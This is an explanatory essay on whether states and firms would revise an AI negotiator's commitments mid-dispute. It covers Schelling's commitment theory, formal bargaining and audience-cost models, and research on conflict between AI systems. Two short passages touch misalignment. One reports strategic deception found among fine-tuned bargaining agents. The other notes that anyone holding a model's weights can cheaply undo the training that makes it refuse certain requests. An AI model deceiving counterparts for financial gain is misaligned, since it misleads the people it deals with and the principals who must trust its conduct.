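# Would states and firms revise an AI negotiator's commitments in the middle of a dispute?

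## Why a commitment that can be revised might be left alone

An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes or answers offers, demands or threats for a state, firm or person, called its principal. The principal can usually change how the system bargains by rewriting its instructions, training it further or installing a different model. Doing so in the middle of a dispute may damage credibility, because others may not believe a bargainer's next position after it has visibly given one up. A principal who expects this may leave the negotiator alone even when its demands are blocking an agreement.

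Suppose a carmaker and a battery supplier each hand next year's contract to an AI negotiator. The carmaker could pay up to $120 a pack and still do better than it would without the contract. The supplier could go down to $100. The carmaker's negotiator has announced that it will pay no more than $105, and the supplier's that it will take no less than $115. Any price between $100 and $120 would suit both firms better than no contract, but both negotiators hold to their incompatible demands and reach no agreement, which is called deadlock. An engineer at the carmaker could easily end it by changing 105 to 115, and the firm would be $5 a pack better off than with no deal. But the supplier would then know that the carmaker's final offers can be revised, and the forty other suppliers that bargain with the same system would know it too if they heard about the change.

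No known study has observed principals making this choice with an AI negotiator, so any answer must rely on theory and partly similar cases.

### The house and the bet

The theory starts with the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He set aside the search for shared gains and studied the part of negotiation in which more for one side means less for the other. Each side would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Whatever figure one side insists on, the other can reply that it would retreat if pressed. Schelling found that this reasoning doesn't settle on an outcome, so he looked at tactics that could produce one. The tactics he studied all involve a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". If one side can no longer retreat, the other has to choose between giving way and getting nothing.

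In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit does little good, since the announcement is false and the seller may know it. So the buyer makes it true by placing a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $18,000 would have left him $2,000 better off than walking away, but with the bet in place it leaves him $3,000 worse off. For any price P above $16,000, his gain is now 20,000 − P − 5,000, which is always negative, while at exactly $16,000 he still gains $4,000. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. Political scientists call this kind of move tying hands, which means attaching a penalty to a later retreat so that others believe a threat or promise now.

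The forfeit has to exceed $4,000, the difference between what the house is worth to the buyer and the limit he has declared. With a forfeit of only $3,000, he would still gain by paying anything up to $17,000, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for nearly that much.

The bet also has a weakness, which Schelling himself pointed out. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party wins nothing from the bet. If the third party accepts, the buyer and seller are back where they began. The buyer can guard against this by choosing someone hard to reach, or by betting with so many people that buying them all off costs too much. In a footnote on a related scheme, Schelling imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating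 them.

A buyer can get the same result without a bet if he acts for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000, the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this. The state or firm behind an AI negotiator, however, seems able to change its instructions at any moment.

The essay later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and greatly influenced game theory. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, who credited Schelling's book with first showing how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

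### What an agent adds

Schelling described two ways a bargaining agent can help its principal commit. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. If Congress writes the American position into law and will not reconvene in time to amend it, American negotiators have a firm position that their counterparts can verify. A principal can also commit by sending its position with a messenger who is out of reach before the deadline. Second, the principal can use an agent with incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a motorist settling a claim out of court, because the company has future accidents to settle and must protect its reputation for carrying out such threats.

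Neither carries over easily to an AI negotiator. The carmaker can change its negotiator's instructions whenever it likes, and the supplier knows that. A language model has no salary or career to protect, though the company that supplies it might have something to protect. A vendor that leased one negotiator to hundreds of clients, and advertised that no client could soften its position mid-deal, would come close to the firms in Schelling's footnote. A principal who signed up with such a vendor would have given up the power to revise before the dispute began. A principal who keeps that power needs another reason to stand firm, and the obvious one is reputation.

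Schelling thought pledging one's reputation was a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. Diplomats who arrange for their critics to accuse them of appeasement at every small concession leave themselves unable to concede. A union that also bargains with other plants can stake its reputation on a wage demand in a way that the management of a single plant cannot. The pledge works only if outsiders learn both the opening position and the final outcome. There must also be other negotiations that a concession would damage, although these may be with the same opponent, who then serves as the audience.

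A principal's credibility cost is what it loses because others see it give up a commitment. It may lose some of its reputation for resolve, which is others' belief, based on its past conduct, that it will stand firm. A government may also face an audience cost, the penalty a leader's own public imposes for making a threat or promise and not keeping it. The carmaker has no voters, but its forty suppliers might see it back down. It would avoid any credibility cost if it could change the number without any of them finding out, though whether a revision can stay hidden is a separate question.

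Schelling argued that a concession brings a party closer to its opponent's terms and also changes the opponent's estimate of how firm that party is. It may expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the opponent sceptical of the next one. A party that intends to concede therefore needs an excuse, ideally a new interpretation of the original commitment that the opponent finds persuasive.

Schelling also warned that commitment can work too well. Suppose two people bargain by post in a society where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Each letter binds its writer on signature, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Both may therefore commit themselves to incompatible terms before reading the other's letter, and lose a sale they both wanted. Once a threat or demand has failed like this, the two sides share an interest in undoing it, but they disagree about how,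 because each way of undoing it leads to a different settlement. A party that simply ignores its commitment damages its reputation, so it must find a way to abandon the commitment without that damage. Schelling thought the parties might be quite unable to manage this together, in which case a deadlock can continue even after everyone regrets it.

### How a principal revises an AI negotiator

It is technically trivial to revise the commitments of present AI negotiators. Most of those in research are language models, programs that produce text and follow written instructions. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) has two chatbots haggle over a 2004 Honda Accord. Each bot has a price limit set by one line of text, $12,500 at the lowest for the seller and $13,500 at the highest for the buyer, so they have a $1,000 range in which to agree. Changing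 the seller's limit to $14,000 would make agreement impossible. *ACE* (2024), which describes a system for coaching people in negotiation, sets its bot's toughness in words as well as numbers, with instructions to "negotiate hard" and a stock rebuff for any bid under $8,000.

Both sets of instructions also tell the bot to keep its limit secret. This is normal in haggling, but it is the opposite of what Schelling recommended. A floor price that the buyer cannot see restrains the bot, but it gives no one else a reason to regard the principal as committed. To turn the floor into a commitment, the principal would have to show it to the buyer and then, which is harder, persuade the buyer that it will not change.

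New instructions can change not only a price but also how a model responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines ways to give a model a surrogate goal, which is something designers add to what an agent cares about so that anyone making threats will target it instead of what the principal really values. The paper's simplest method is to prompt the model to adopt the goal, with an explanation of the idea and examples that distinguish threats against the surrogate from ordinary threats and from remarks that are not threats.

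Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) fine-tuned bargaining agents in simulated markets, found strategic deception among their behaviours, and warned that the same could happen wherever developers train agents to maximise financial returns. Fine-tuning takes longer than editing a sentence in the instructions and leaves no edited text to inspect, so a rival would have to infer what had changed from the next offers. Replacing the model altogether is even cruder, because a new model with the old instructions may concede earlier or later than its predecessor did, and the principal may not have intended either.

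An override is a smaller step than any of these. If a manager at the carmaker reads the supplier's last message and accepts $115 for this one contract, the negotiator keeps its general policy for the next one. This might hurt the carmaker's reputation less than a revision would, but it might also teach suppliers to ask for the manager.

The direction of a revision probably matters more to a principal's reputation than the method. Moving from $105 to $115 is a concession, while moving from $105 to $102 because the supplier seems short of orders is a hardening. Nobody would take the hardening for weakness, but it does show that the earlier "final" figure was open to change, and a supplier about to accept $105 would have reason to complain. A revision can also correct a mistake. If the negotiator had counted freight charges twice and correcting the error raises its limit to $111, the carmaker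 has conceded nothing, because the system is now doing what the carmaker wanted all along.

A supplier may be unable to tell a repair from a concession, since the offer goes up in both cases. A carmaker that wants to concede therefore has good reason to announce a software fault, and a carmaker with a real fault has to expect disbelief. This is Schelling's excuse again, though it should be easier to believe than most because software does have faults. Suppliers would presumably believe it less the more it was used.

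### The dispute over lock-in

Much of the interest in this question comes from a disagreement about more advanced systems. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether technical research specifically to prevent conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs) is worth doing. AGIs are systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. One fear behind such research is that AI systems will make bad bargaining commitments early and be unable to escape them.

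Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of that series, explains that an agent often has to commit before it knows what its counterpart has committed to. If it thinks the counterpart will probably yield, it may do best to accept only a narrow range of settlements. Two agents that reason this way can end up with ranges that do not overlap. Better technology for making commitments believable does not remove the problem, and Clifton suggests that it could make it worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often. The hope is to give early AI systems and their overseers a good enough starting point that they avoid locking in catastrophic commitments.

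DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a faster version of the crossed letters from 1956. It sets out the 2026 research plan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either has checked, and together they will have claimed 120 per cent.

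Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that the development process may fix a system's prior beliefs, or its preferences about how to divide gains, without any developer choosing them. Parties may also have reason to lock in agreements early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) accepts that most people would rather delay long-lasting agreements, but argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while both sides are unsure how the future will go, so they disappear if the parties wait.

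The natural objection to the fear is that if two AI negotiators deadlock, somebody will notice and retrain one of them. Torges describes a benign version in which two laboratories release early systems that interact badly, and each laboratory adjusts its later releases until the systems interact well. Torges thinks the chance of this depends a good deal on how fast and how continuously AI develops.

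In the worst cases, a commitment might be left alone because a conflict between powerful systems could do its damage before anyone has time to retrain them. But in a tariff quarrel or a dispute over a supply contract, the principals have weeks to revise their negotiators. If they leave a commitment alone in those cases, the reason has to be that they don't want to revise it.

Torges explains part of the reasoning with a standard game. Two friends would both rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they choose only once, and one chooses first, the other follows. If they choose every week, each has a reason to spend an evening alone if that might persuade the other to give in for later weeks. Successive releases of an AI system resemble the weekly version. A developer could end a deadlock by revising its system's commitments in the next release,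 but it also has a reason to hold out, because the other side might revise its own instead.

A footnote to DiGiovanni's agenda gives the rest of the reasoning. Suppose two AIs each demand 60 per cent, and each could commit to dropping its demand if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one. Such commitments should prevent a clash, but each AI might keep its demand unconditional because a visible readiness to back off could invite the other to demand more. The footnote concerns AI systems choosing their own commitments, but the same reasoning applies equally to their principals. If a carmaker is known to retrain its negotiator whenever talks reach deadlock, every supplier has a reason to stall.

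The agenda's own remedy is to leave the demands unchanged and reduce the harm done when they clash. In one example, one side demands half of what is at stake and the other demands 80 per cent, with a doomsday device in reserve. Both keep their demands but agree beforehand that, if talks fail, they will fight without the device. Such an agreement could spare principals some of the harm of deadlock without either side visibly backing down. According to DiGiovanni, it is still partly an open question when each side would find it in its own interest to accept one.

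One difficulty for this reply is that a negotiator's demands are not commitments in Schelling's sense if the principal can revise the negotiator without penalty. A rival who understands this should ignore the demands, so the principal has no credibility to lose by revising. If the rival does believe the demands, it must expect a retreat to hurt the principal. Running the negotiator on a machine does not by itself make the demands firmer. The easier retraining becomes, the more the commitment depends on reputation, which plays the same role here as the $5,000 forfeit.

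Current theory of AI bargaining offers little help here. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two agents that first decide which commitments to make, what to find out about each other and how to prepare. They then bargain, and either agree or lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 and 70 per cent, and fall back on whatever each would do without a deal. The model treats only two agents at a time, so it does not explicitly account for reputational incentives, and it does not represent strategic choices by the AIs' human developers. DiGiovanni lists both as simplifications to relax later and calls none of the model's simplifications trivial. These two are decisive in the carmaker's case, because they leave out the forty suppliers who are watching and the engineer who could change the number.

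### Three claims to test

The reply depends on three claims. The first is that a revision hurts the carmaker's credibility, which is true only if suppliers who see it concede come to think it less firm. They might instead take the change for a software fix, or judge the carmaker by its order book and cash and ignore how it behaved last time.

The second claim is that principals anticipate the harm from revising a commitment. A manager who never thinks about the other suppliers will change the number however much it harms the firm later. A manager who overestimates that harm may instead accept a deadlock to protect a reputation that nobody is tracking, and leave the negotiator unchanged even though the first claim is false.

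The last claim is that the expected cost is large enough to stop them. Suppose the battery contract covers a million packs a year, so that conceding at $115 is worth $5 million more to the carmaker than no contract, and the carmaker also buys $2 billion of parts a year from the forty other suppliers. If a visible concession raises those suppliers' prices by half a per cent, it costs $10 million a year and the carmaker should leave its negotiator alone. If it raises them by a tenth of a per cent, it costs $2 million, and the engineer should change the number.

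## Formal models of the cost of backing down

Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of bargaining in which a state, firm or person announces a demand and can withdraw it later, but suffers a loss for visibly conceding. None of the models discussed here includes an AI negotiator, but the principal of one is in much the same position if others would notice a revision to the AI's commitments.

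The models take the size of the cost as given. A principal can use them to work out what to do if the cost of a revision is 20, but only evidence about real audiences can show whether the cost is 20.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Two principals are dividing a prize worth 100. The first principal's AI negotiator demands 70 and the rival's demands 50, which is 20 more than the prize in total. If neither side moves, both get 0. The first principal can revise its negotiator's demand and accept the 50 that the rival's demand leaves, but it then loses credibility worth c. Or it can hold its demand and get 70 if the rival gives way, which has probability p.

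The principal gets 50 − c from revising and an average of 70p from holding, so holding is better when p > (50 − c)/70. If revision costs nothing, the principal should hold only if it thinks the rival is at least 71 per cent likely to give way. If c is 20, a 43 per cent chance is enough. If c is above 50, revising is worse than deadlock, so the principal never revises, even when it is certain that the rival won't move either.

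Suppose the rival faces the same cost. The principal's demand of 70 leaves the rival 30, so it gets 30 − c if it gives way. It does better to hold if the chance that the principal gives way is above (30 − c)/50.

| Cost of revising, c | The principal holds if the rival's chance of giving way is above | The rival holds if the principal's chance of giving way is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 60% |
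| 20 | 43% | 20% |
| 40 | 14% | always holds |
| 60 | always holds | always holds |

If the cost of backing down is 60, both sides are stuck. An engineer on either side could end the deadlock by revising the AI negotiator's commitment, but neither principal wants its own engineer to do so. If the cost is 40, only the rival is stuck, and a principal who knows this should concede. The greedier side gives way here because its demand leaves the other side too little to make up for the loss of face.

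When revision costs each side 20, each would rather concede than deadlock, but would prefer that the other concede. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone), the principal holds and the rival concedes, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each side concedes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between holding and conceding, and the chance of deadlock is 46 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when revision is free.

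The example starts with incompatible demands already on the table. A principal who knew all these numbers beforehand might not have asked for 70.

### When both sides know the cost

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), two bargainers simultaneously announce the share of a cake they each want. Either can later accept less, at a cost that both know and that grows with the size of the retreat. If the demands clash, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, after subtracting each side's cost of retreating. Muthoo proved that the model has only one equilibrium, in which deadlock does not occur and a bargainer's share rises with its cost of conceding one more slice. Chlass and Miettinen summarise this line of work as showing that, when the costs are known and each side chooses whether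 to bear them, commitment typically affects only who gets what.

On this account, the side that would suffer more from revising its commitments gets a bigger share and, because the other side anticipates this, never has to revise them.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the talks go on for as many rounds as the parties need. In each round both sides announce demands. If these clash, each side decides whether to stick or to accept what the other has offered, and accepting costs k for every unit conceded. If both stick, they lose some value by waiting and start again with new demands. When the two sides are equally patient and reach agreement at once, their shares z₁ and z₂ must satisfy

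k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁.

If k is 1 for both, either side can get anything from a third to two thirds of the prize. If the first side's k rises to 3, that side gets between 60 and 80 per cent. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, had found the same range in a single-round version.

Very lopsided divisions are ruled out because a party about to receive almost nothing can raise its demand slightly and hold to it. Any concession would leave that party worse off than no deal, while the other side still has nearly everything and would rather concede a little than lose a round. Asking for too much therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment, so a principal that trains its negotiator to make extreme demands may make its rival unwilling to back down.

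Agreement is immediate in this model if the two sides know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for both. Strangers may take longer, starting with extreme demands and softening them round by round. Dutta derives a limit on this delay that rises with the cost of conceding. If each round of waiting destroys 5 per cent of the remaining value, the limit is 7 rounds when k is 1 for both sides and 34 rounds when k is 10, by which time more than four fifths of the value has gone. So a cost of conceding can help one side get a larger share, but it can also prolong the dispute if both sides have it.

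Dutta assumes that accepting the other side's offer within a round is costly but that returning with a lower demand in the next round carries no cost, which matters a good deal for AI negotiators. Dutta reasons that a political audience notices an explicit concession more easily than a new opening position. In talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago, and the Canadian public's reaction left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round they sidestepped the sovereignty question, which in effect abandoned the earlier demand, and did not face the same constraint.

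If audiences generally behave like this, a principal can wait for talks to break off, make its negotiator softer, and resume with little penalty. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) and Basak and Deb (2020) instead assume that any final share below the first announced demand carries a penalty, however many rounds have passed. The right assumption depends on whether the audience compares the settlement with the latest demand or the original one, which theory alone cannot show.

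### When neither side knows who will be stuck

If known costs lead to agreement, something else must explain deadlock. In 1982, Vincent Crawford proposed uncertainty about those costs, in the first formal model of the commitment tactics that Schelling had described. In the model, two parties announce demands before they know what it would cost them to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own cost but not the other's, then chooses whether to back down.

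Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a simple form. Backing down costs a party more than the whole prize with probability q and nothing otherwise. For any q between 0 and 1, the model has an equilibrium in which the parties deadlock with probability q², the chance that backing down is too costly for both. If q is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of deadlock.

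A small calculation shows why parties run that risk. Suppose q is 20 per cent and both sides are about to demand 50 out of 100, but one considers asking for 65 instead. There is a 4 per cent chance that neither can back down, which lowers the first side's expected payoff by 2. If the rival can back down, it will, because it won't risk treating the demand for 65 as a bluff. The rival then concedes the full 65, or splits the difference if the first side backs down too. On average, the higher demand is worth about 55, compared with 50 for the original demand. Both parties can reason this way, so each may gamble that the other will be able to back down.

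In politics, what each side would lose by backing down often becomes public before either has to concede. Dutta gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who clashed with the government over what an anti-corruption bill should contain. At first nobody knew which side the public would take. Huge rallies and opinion polls then made it obvious that Hazare could not back down without losing credibility with his supporters, and the government, which had less to lose, gave way.

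Dutta finds that publicity alone does not remove deadlock if the cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitive. If costs can also take any value in between, and each side observes them with a little error, deadlock disappears when both sides face the same cost. As in the worked example at a cost of 40, the side with the bigger demand has to back down. Each side therefore wants to make the smaller demand, and both lower their planned demands until they are compatible. Two principals with the same cost can still deadlock once they have made incompatible demands, but if they had foreseen the cost, they should have asked for less.

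Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a much more pessimistic result in 2008, which Miettinen reviews in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), part of a handbook edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. In their model, each side either stays flexible or pays a small fee to attempt a commitment. The attempt succeeds with probability q, as before. A side that succeeds cannot accept less than it demanded, while one that fails is free to settle. Only the attempt carries a fee, since withdrawal is either free or impossible.

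In this model, the fee is worth paying only for an aggressive demand, because a flexible bargainer could get a moderate share anyway. Staying flexible to avoid a clash also gains little if the rival may be demanding nearly everything. Both sides therefore try to commit to the entire prize, and they deadlock with probability q², which is 81 per cent if attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time. Miettinen concedes that commitment this reliable is probably as unrealistic as perfect commitment.

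Later work qualified the result. Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019) showed that bargaining is efficient again if one side moves first and the other sees exactly what the first has tried to commit to. The first side then leaves the second enough that the second doesn't want to risk a clash. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), commitments wear off at random and bargainers can make new ones, which leads to delay rather than a permanent loss. This model is probably closer to the situation of an AI negotiator, whose principal may review its instructions again a week later.

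In these models, each side has a substantial chance of being unable to retreat. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studies the case where that chance is tiny. A buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it. If the prices clash, each side learns privately whether its attempt has worked. A side that isn't bound can insist on its price or compromise, and if both compromise, they trade at a price between their proposals. Tatur proves that when the chance of being bound is small enough, both sides try to commit to slightly incompatible prices and each then compromises unless it is bound, so they fail to trade only if both are bound.

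Even these weak commitments affect the price. If both sides bargain equally well and care only about money, a seller who is bound 2 per cent of the time gets about two thirds of the gains from trade against a buyer who is bound 1 per cent of the time. The split depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, even when both are close to zero.

Tatur then lets a bound party retreat at a cost drawn at random. As long as prohibitive costs remain possible, a party's share in the equilibria that seem most plausible depends on how often it faces some cost, and larger costs often add nothing. An unbound party in those equilibria is indifferent between insisting and compromising, so even a small cost of retreating makes it insist. This makes it more plausible that principals might leave their negotiators alone, because the loss of credibility from overriding them only has to be large enough to tip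 a close decision.

Tatur's opening example also shows that a public red line may do little to bind a government. On 15 May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told the public there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that broke almost all of his red lines. Tatur suggests that the announcements may still have improved the starting point for the final compromise, but the example is only motivation for the model, not a test of it.

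### Audience costs

In a 1994 model by the political scientist James Fearon, two governments face each other in a public crisis. At any moment either can attack, back down or let the crisis escalate further, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows the longer the crisis lasts. Governments that care less about the issue tend to back down early, while the audience cost is still small, so staying in becomes evidence of resolve. Past a certain point, backing down is worse than fighting for both sides, and neither will do it. The government whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to back down.

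In the worked example, let c start at zero and rise by 5 a week for both sides. After week 6 the rival will no longer revise. The principal can still gain by conceding until week 10, though the gain shrinks by 5 with each week of delay. After that, neither side has any reason to concede. A principal facing costs like these should revise early or not at all. An AI negotiator that repeats its "final" offer in public every day could push its principal past the point where revising is worthwhile without anyone having decided to do so.

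In 1997 Fearon distinguished tying hands, where a government loses something only if it backs down, from sinking costs, where it spends something now that it won't get back whatever it does later. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that mobilising troops does some of each, because the government bears the expense at once and the mobilisation also changes what it stands to gain from fighting.

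Sinking costs and tying hands affect the decision to revise differently. If the principal in the worked example spends 20 on training a tough negotiator, it has lost the 20 whether it revises or holds, and it should still revise unless the rival is more than 71 per cent likely to give way. The expense may persuade the rival that the principal cares about the prize, but it gives the principal no reason to hold. If the principal instead announces the negotiator's limit and would lose 20 in reputation by moving it, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does.

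### What the cost consists of

The single number c has at least three parts. One is the reaction of the principal's own public. Dutta (2023) notes that this reaction depends on how much the public supports the announced demand, not directly on how much the leader values the prize, so a government could face a large cost for conceding something it hardly wants. Survey experiments have tried to measure this part. In a firm, the board or shareholders may play a role similar to the public's.

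Backing down can also lead the same rival to demand more in later disputes. If a revision leads the rival to take 2 more in each of ten later disputes, the principal loses 20, which is enough to lower the threshold from 71 to 43 per cent. If the two will have no later disputes, the revision causes no such loss.

The rest of the cost comes from third parties, such as the carmaker's forty other suppliers. According to Tatur, this part may be small because the principal may never deal with a given observer on a matter where its firmness counts, the observer may not learn what happened, or the principal may find an acceptable excuse. If each of the forty suppliers has a one in ten chance of hearing about the revision, and would extract an extra 2 if it did, the expected cost is 8, compared with 80 if all of them were certain to hear.

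Backing down carries almost none of these costs in a one-off dispute between strangers if nobody else hears about it. Tatur also lists conscience and contracts as sources of commitment, and a contract that penalises retreat would still bind the principal in such a dispute. Without such a contract, the principal should revise the commitment whenever its chance of winning is below 71 per cent, the threshold when backing down has no cost.

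### Very large stakes

Deadlock had a payoff of zero in the worked example, but a trade war or a factory without batteries is worse. If the principal instead loses L in a deadlock, holding has an expected payoff of 70p − (1 − p)L, which beats revising only if p > (50 − c + L)/(70 + L). When L was zero, a principal with a credibility cost of 60 never revised. If L is 100, it should revise unless the rival is at least 53 per cent likely to give way. If L is 1,000, that threshold rises to 93 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as L grows, whatever the fixed credibility cost.

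Rivals can also work out that a side is more likely to give way when deadlock would be terrible for it. In the Cold War, NATO said it would answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, recalls that the French did not believe the United States would accept nuclear war to defend Paris, and eventually built their own nuclear weapons. But if deadlock would be equally terrible for the rival, the rival is also more likely to give way, and each side may hold out because it expects the other to do so.

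A clash can do much less damage when disputes are repeated. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who bargain over a new surplus in every period, and incompatible commitments destroy only that period's surplus. A principal with many contracts still to come is hurt less by losing one and has more reputation to protect. The prospect of losing credibility should therefore deter revision most in long relationships where the stakes of each dispute are modest.

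Patell and Guest examine the opposite case, where the gain from breaking a commitment is enormous. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without that reassurance, some adversaries might be tempted to attack before it could. A public promise would be a way of tying hands, but it would reassure them only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded what even a highly aggressive American government expected to gain. Patell and Guest think ordinary audience costs are probably too small for that.

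Patell and Guest also doubt that the usual audiences would punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other states normally hold one another to account through later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need to care about those dealings. Patell and Guest expect some deterrent to remain, because a government may not want to be seen as a tyrant, but not enough by itself. They also consider deposits that a state would forfeit if it broke its word. Like Schelling's bet, these do not depend on anyone's opinion of the state, but they too would have to be very large.

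Their argument concerns a promise of restraint, whereas the carmaker's negotiator has made a demand. In both cases, a party departs from its commitment when the gain from doing so exceeds c. In a tariff quarrel or a supply contract, the gain is usually modest and the parties expect to meet again, so the objection is much weaker. It would apply to a firm that would close without this one contract.

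Patell and Guest raise another difficulty that does apply to everyday disputes. Standard models of signalling assume that a government's underlying preferences stay the same, but officials leave and those who remain change their minds. Patell and Guest argue that AI systems can change too, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A state that had built restraint into a model might therefore have to show its adversaries that nobody had altered the model since.

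## Formal models of what the rival can see

A principal loses credibility only if somebody notices its retreat. The models of withdrawal costs assume that everyone notices, but the carmaker's engineer can change 105 to 115 on a computer no supplier can inspect. How much credibility the carmaker loses depends on how much the supplier could see of both the original instruction and the change.

Economists have modeled delegation since the 1980s. In these models, a principal gives an agent a contract or instructions, and the rival reacts to what it knows of them. The agents are mostly managers, unions and diplomats, and the principal usually needs the agent's consent to change a contract. Changing an AI negotiator's instructions doesn't require its consent, so they are easier to change than almost any contract in this literature.

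### Contracts the rival can and cannot read

In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) vary the contract in one small bargaining game. In an illustrative version with dollar amounts, a seller makes a buyer a single offer, either a stingy one worth $10 million to the buyer or a generous one worth $30 million. A buyer who refuses gets nothing. The seller prefers the stingy offer and expects the buyer to accept it, since $10 million is better than nothing. The buyer would do better if the seller expected the buyer to refuse the stingy offer.

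Suppose the buyer signs a contract with a bank that, like Schelling's $5,000 bet, penalizes it for giving in: it owes the bank an extra $11 million if it accepts the stingy offer. If the seller can read this contract and nobody can change it, the seller makes the generous offer.

A published limit can also prevent a deal. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2000) models a seller who forbids an intermediary to sell below a minimum price and pays a commission on anything above it. The seller can gain substantially, but loses the sale whenever the minimum exceeds the most the buyer would pay.

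If the seller cannot read the buyer's contract, it has to guess whether the contract has a penalty clause. It may make the generous offer because it expects one, or the stingy offer because it doesn't. The buyer cannot change the seller's guess by signing a contract the seller will never see.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) showed that secret contracts produce the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they do, a clause that the principal wrote only to motivate its agent or share risk can also commit the agent. Something similar could happen with AI negotiators. If a vendor trains all its systems to reject unusual prices as a guard against fraud, suppliers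 may expect a rejection without seeing a particular buyer's instructions.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

If the buyer and the bank can rewrite their contract after the seller makes a stingy offer, both gain if the bank waives the penalty for a small fee. The penalty would otherwise keep the buyer from accepting and gaining $10 million, and the bank collects no penalty from a buyer who refuses. The seller foresees this and makes the stingy offer, even if it has read the original contract. A clause forbidding changes would not help much, because the parties could agree to drop that too. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not usually interfere when both parties want to replace a contract.

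Some commitment survives renegotiation if the parties to the contract have different information. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm whose contract with its workers would keep output high if a competitor entered the market. After entry, the firm and its workers would both prefer to cut output. If they have the same information, they rewrite the contract, so it doesn't deter entry. But if the firm has private information, it may have reason to misreport it. The two sides may then be unable to agree on the cut, so the threat of high output remains believable.

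Gerratana and Koçkesen get a similar result by assuming that the bank cannot see the seller's offer. Suppose the buyer pays the bank $5 million if it accepts any offer, and the bank pays the buyer $5 million if it refuses. After a stingy offer, the buyer ends up with $5 million either way, so it is willing to refuse. If the buyer asks the bank for easier terms, the bank assumes that the offer was generous and the buyer is trying to avoid the fee, so it says no. The seller can therefore expect the buyer to refuse a stingy offer, and makes the generous one.

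| The buyer's contract with the bank | The seller's offer |
|---|---|
| The seller can read it and nobody can change it | Generous |
| The seller cannot read it and nobody can change it | Either |
| The parties can change it and both see the seller's offer | Stingy |
| The parties can change it but the bank cannot see the seller's offer | Can be generous |

The bank's ignorance does not help in every game. In a version of the Bach-or-Stravinsky game where one friend chooses first, a contract that the parties can rewrite does not change the outcome, even if the third party cannot see the first choice.

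A 1995 model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard is closer to the case where a principal publishes its AI negotiator's instructions and may then change them in private. As Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise it, a principal announces its agent's contract, can secretly renegotiate it, and then competes with an outside party. The announcement sometimes has commitment value, depending on whether aggression by one side makes the other more or less aggressive and whether each side's actions help or hurt the other.

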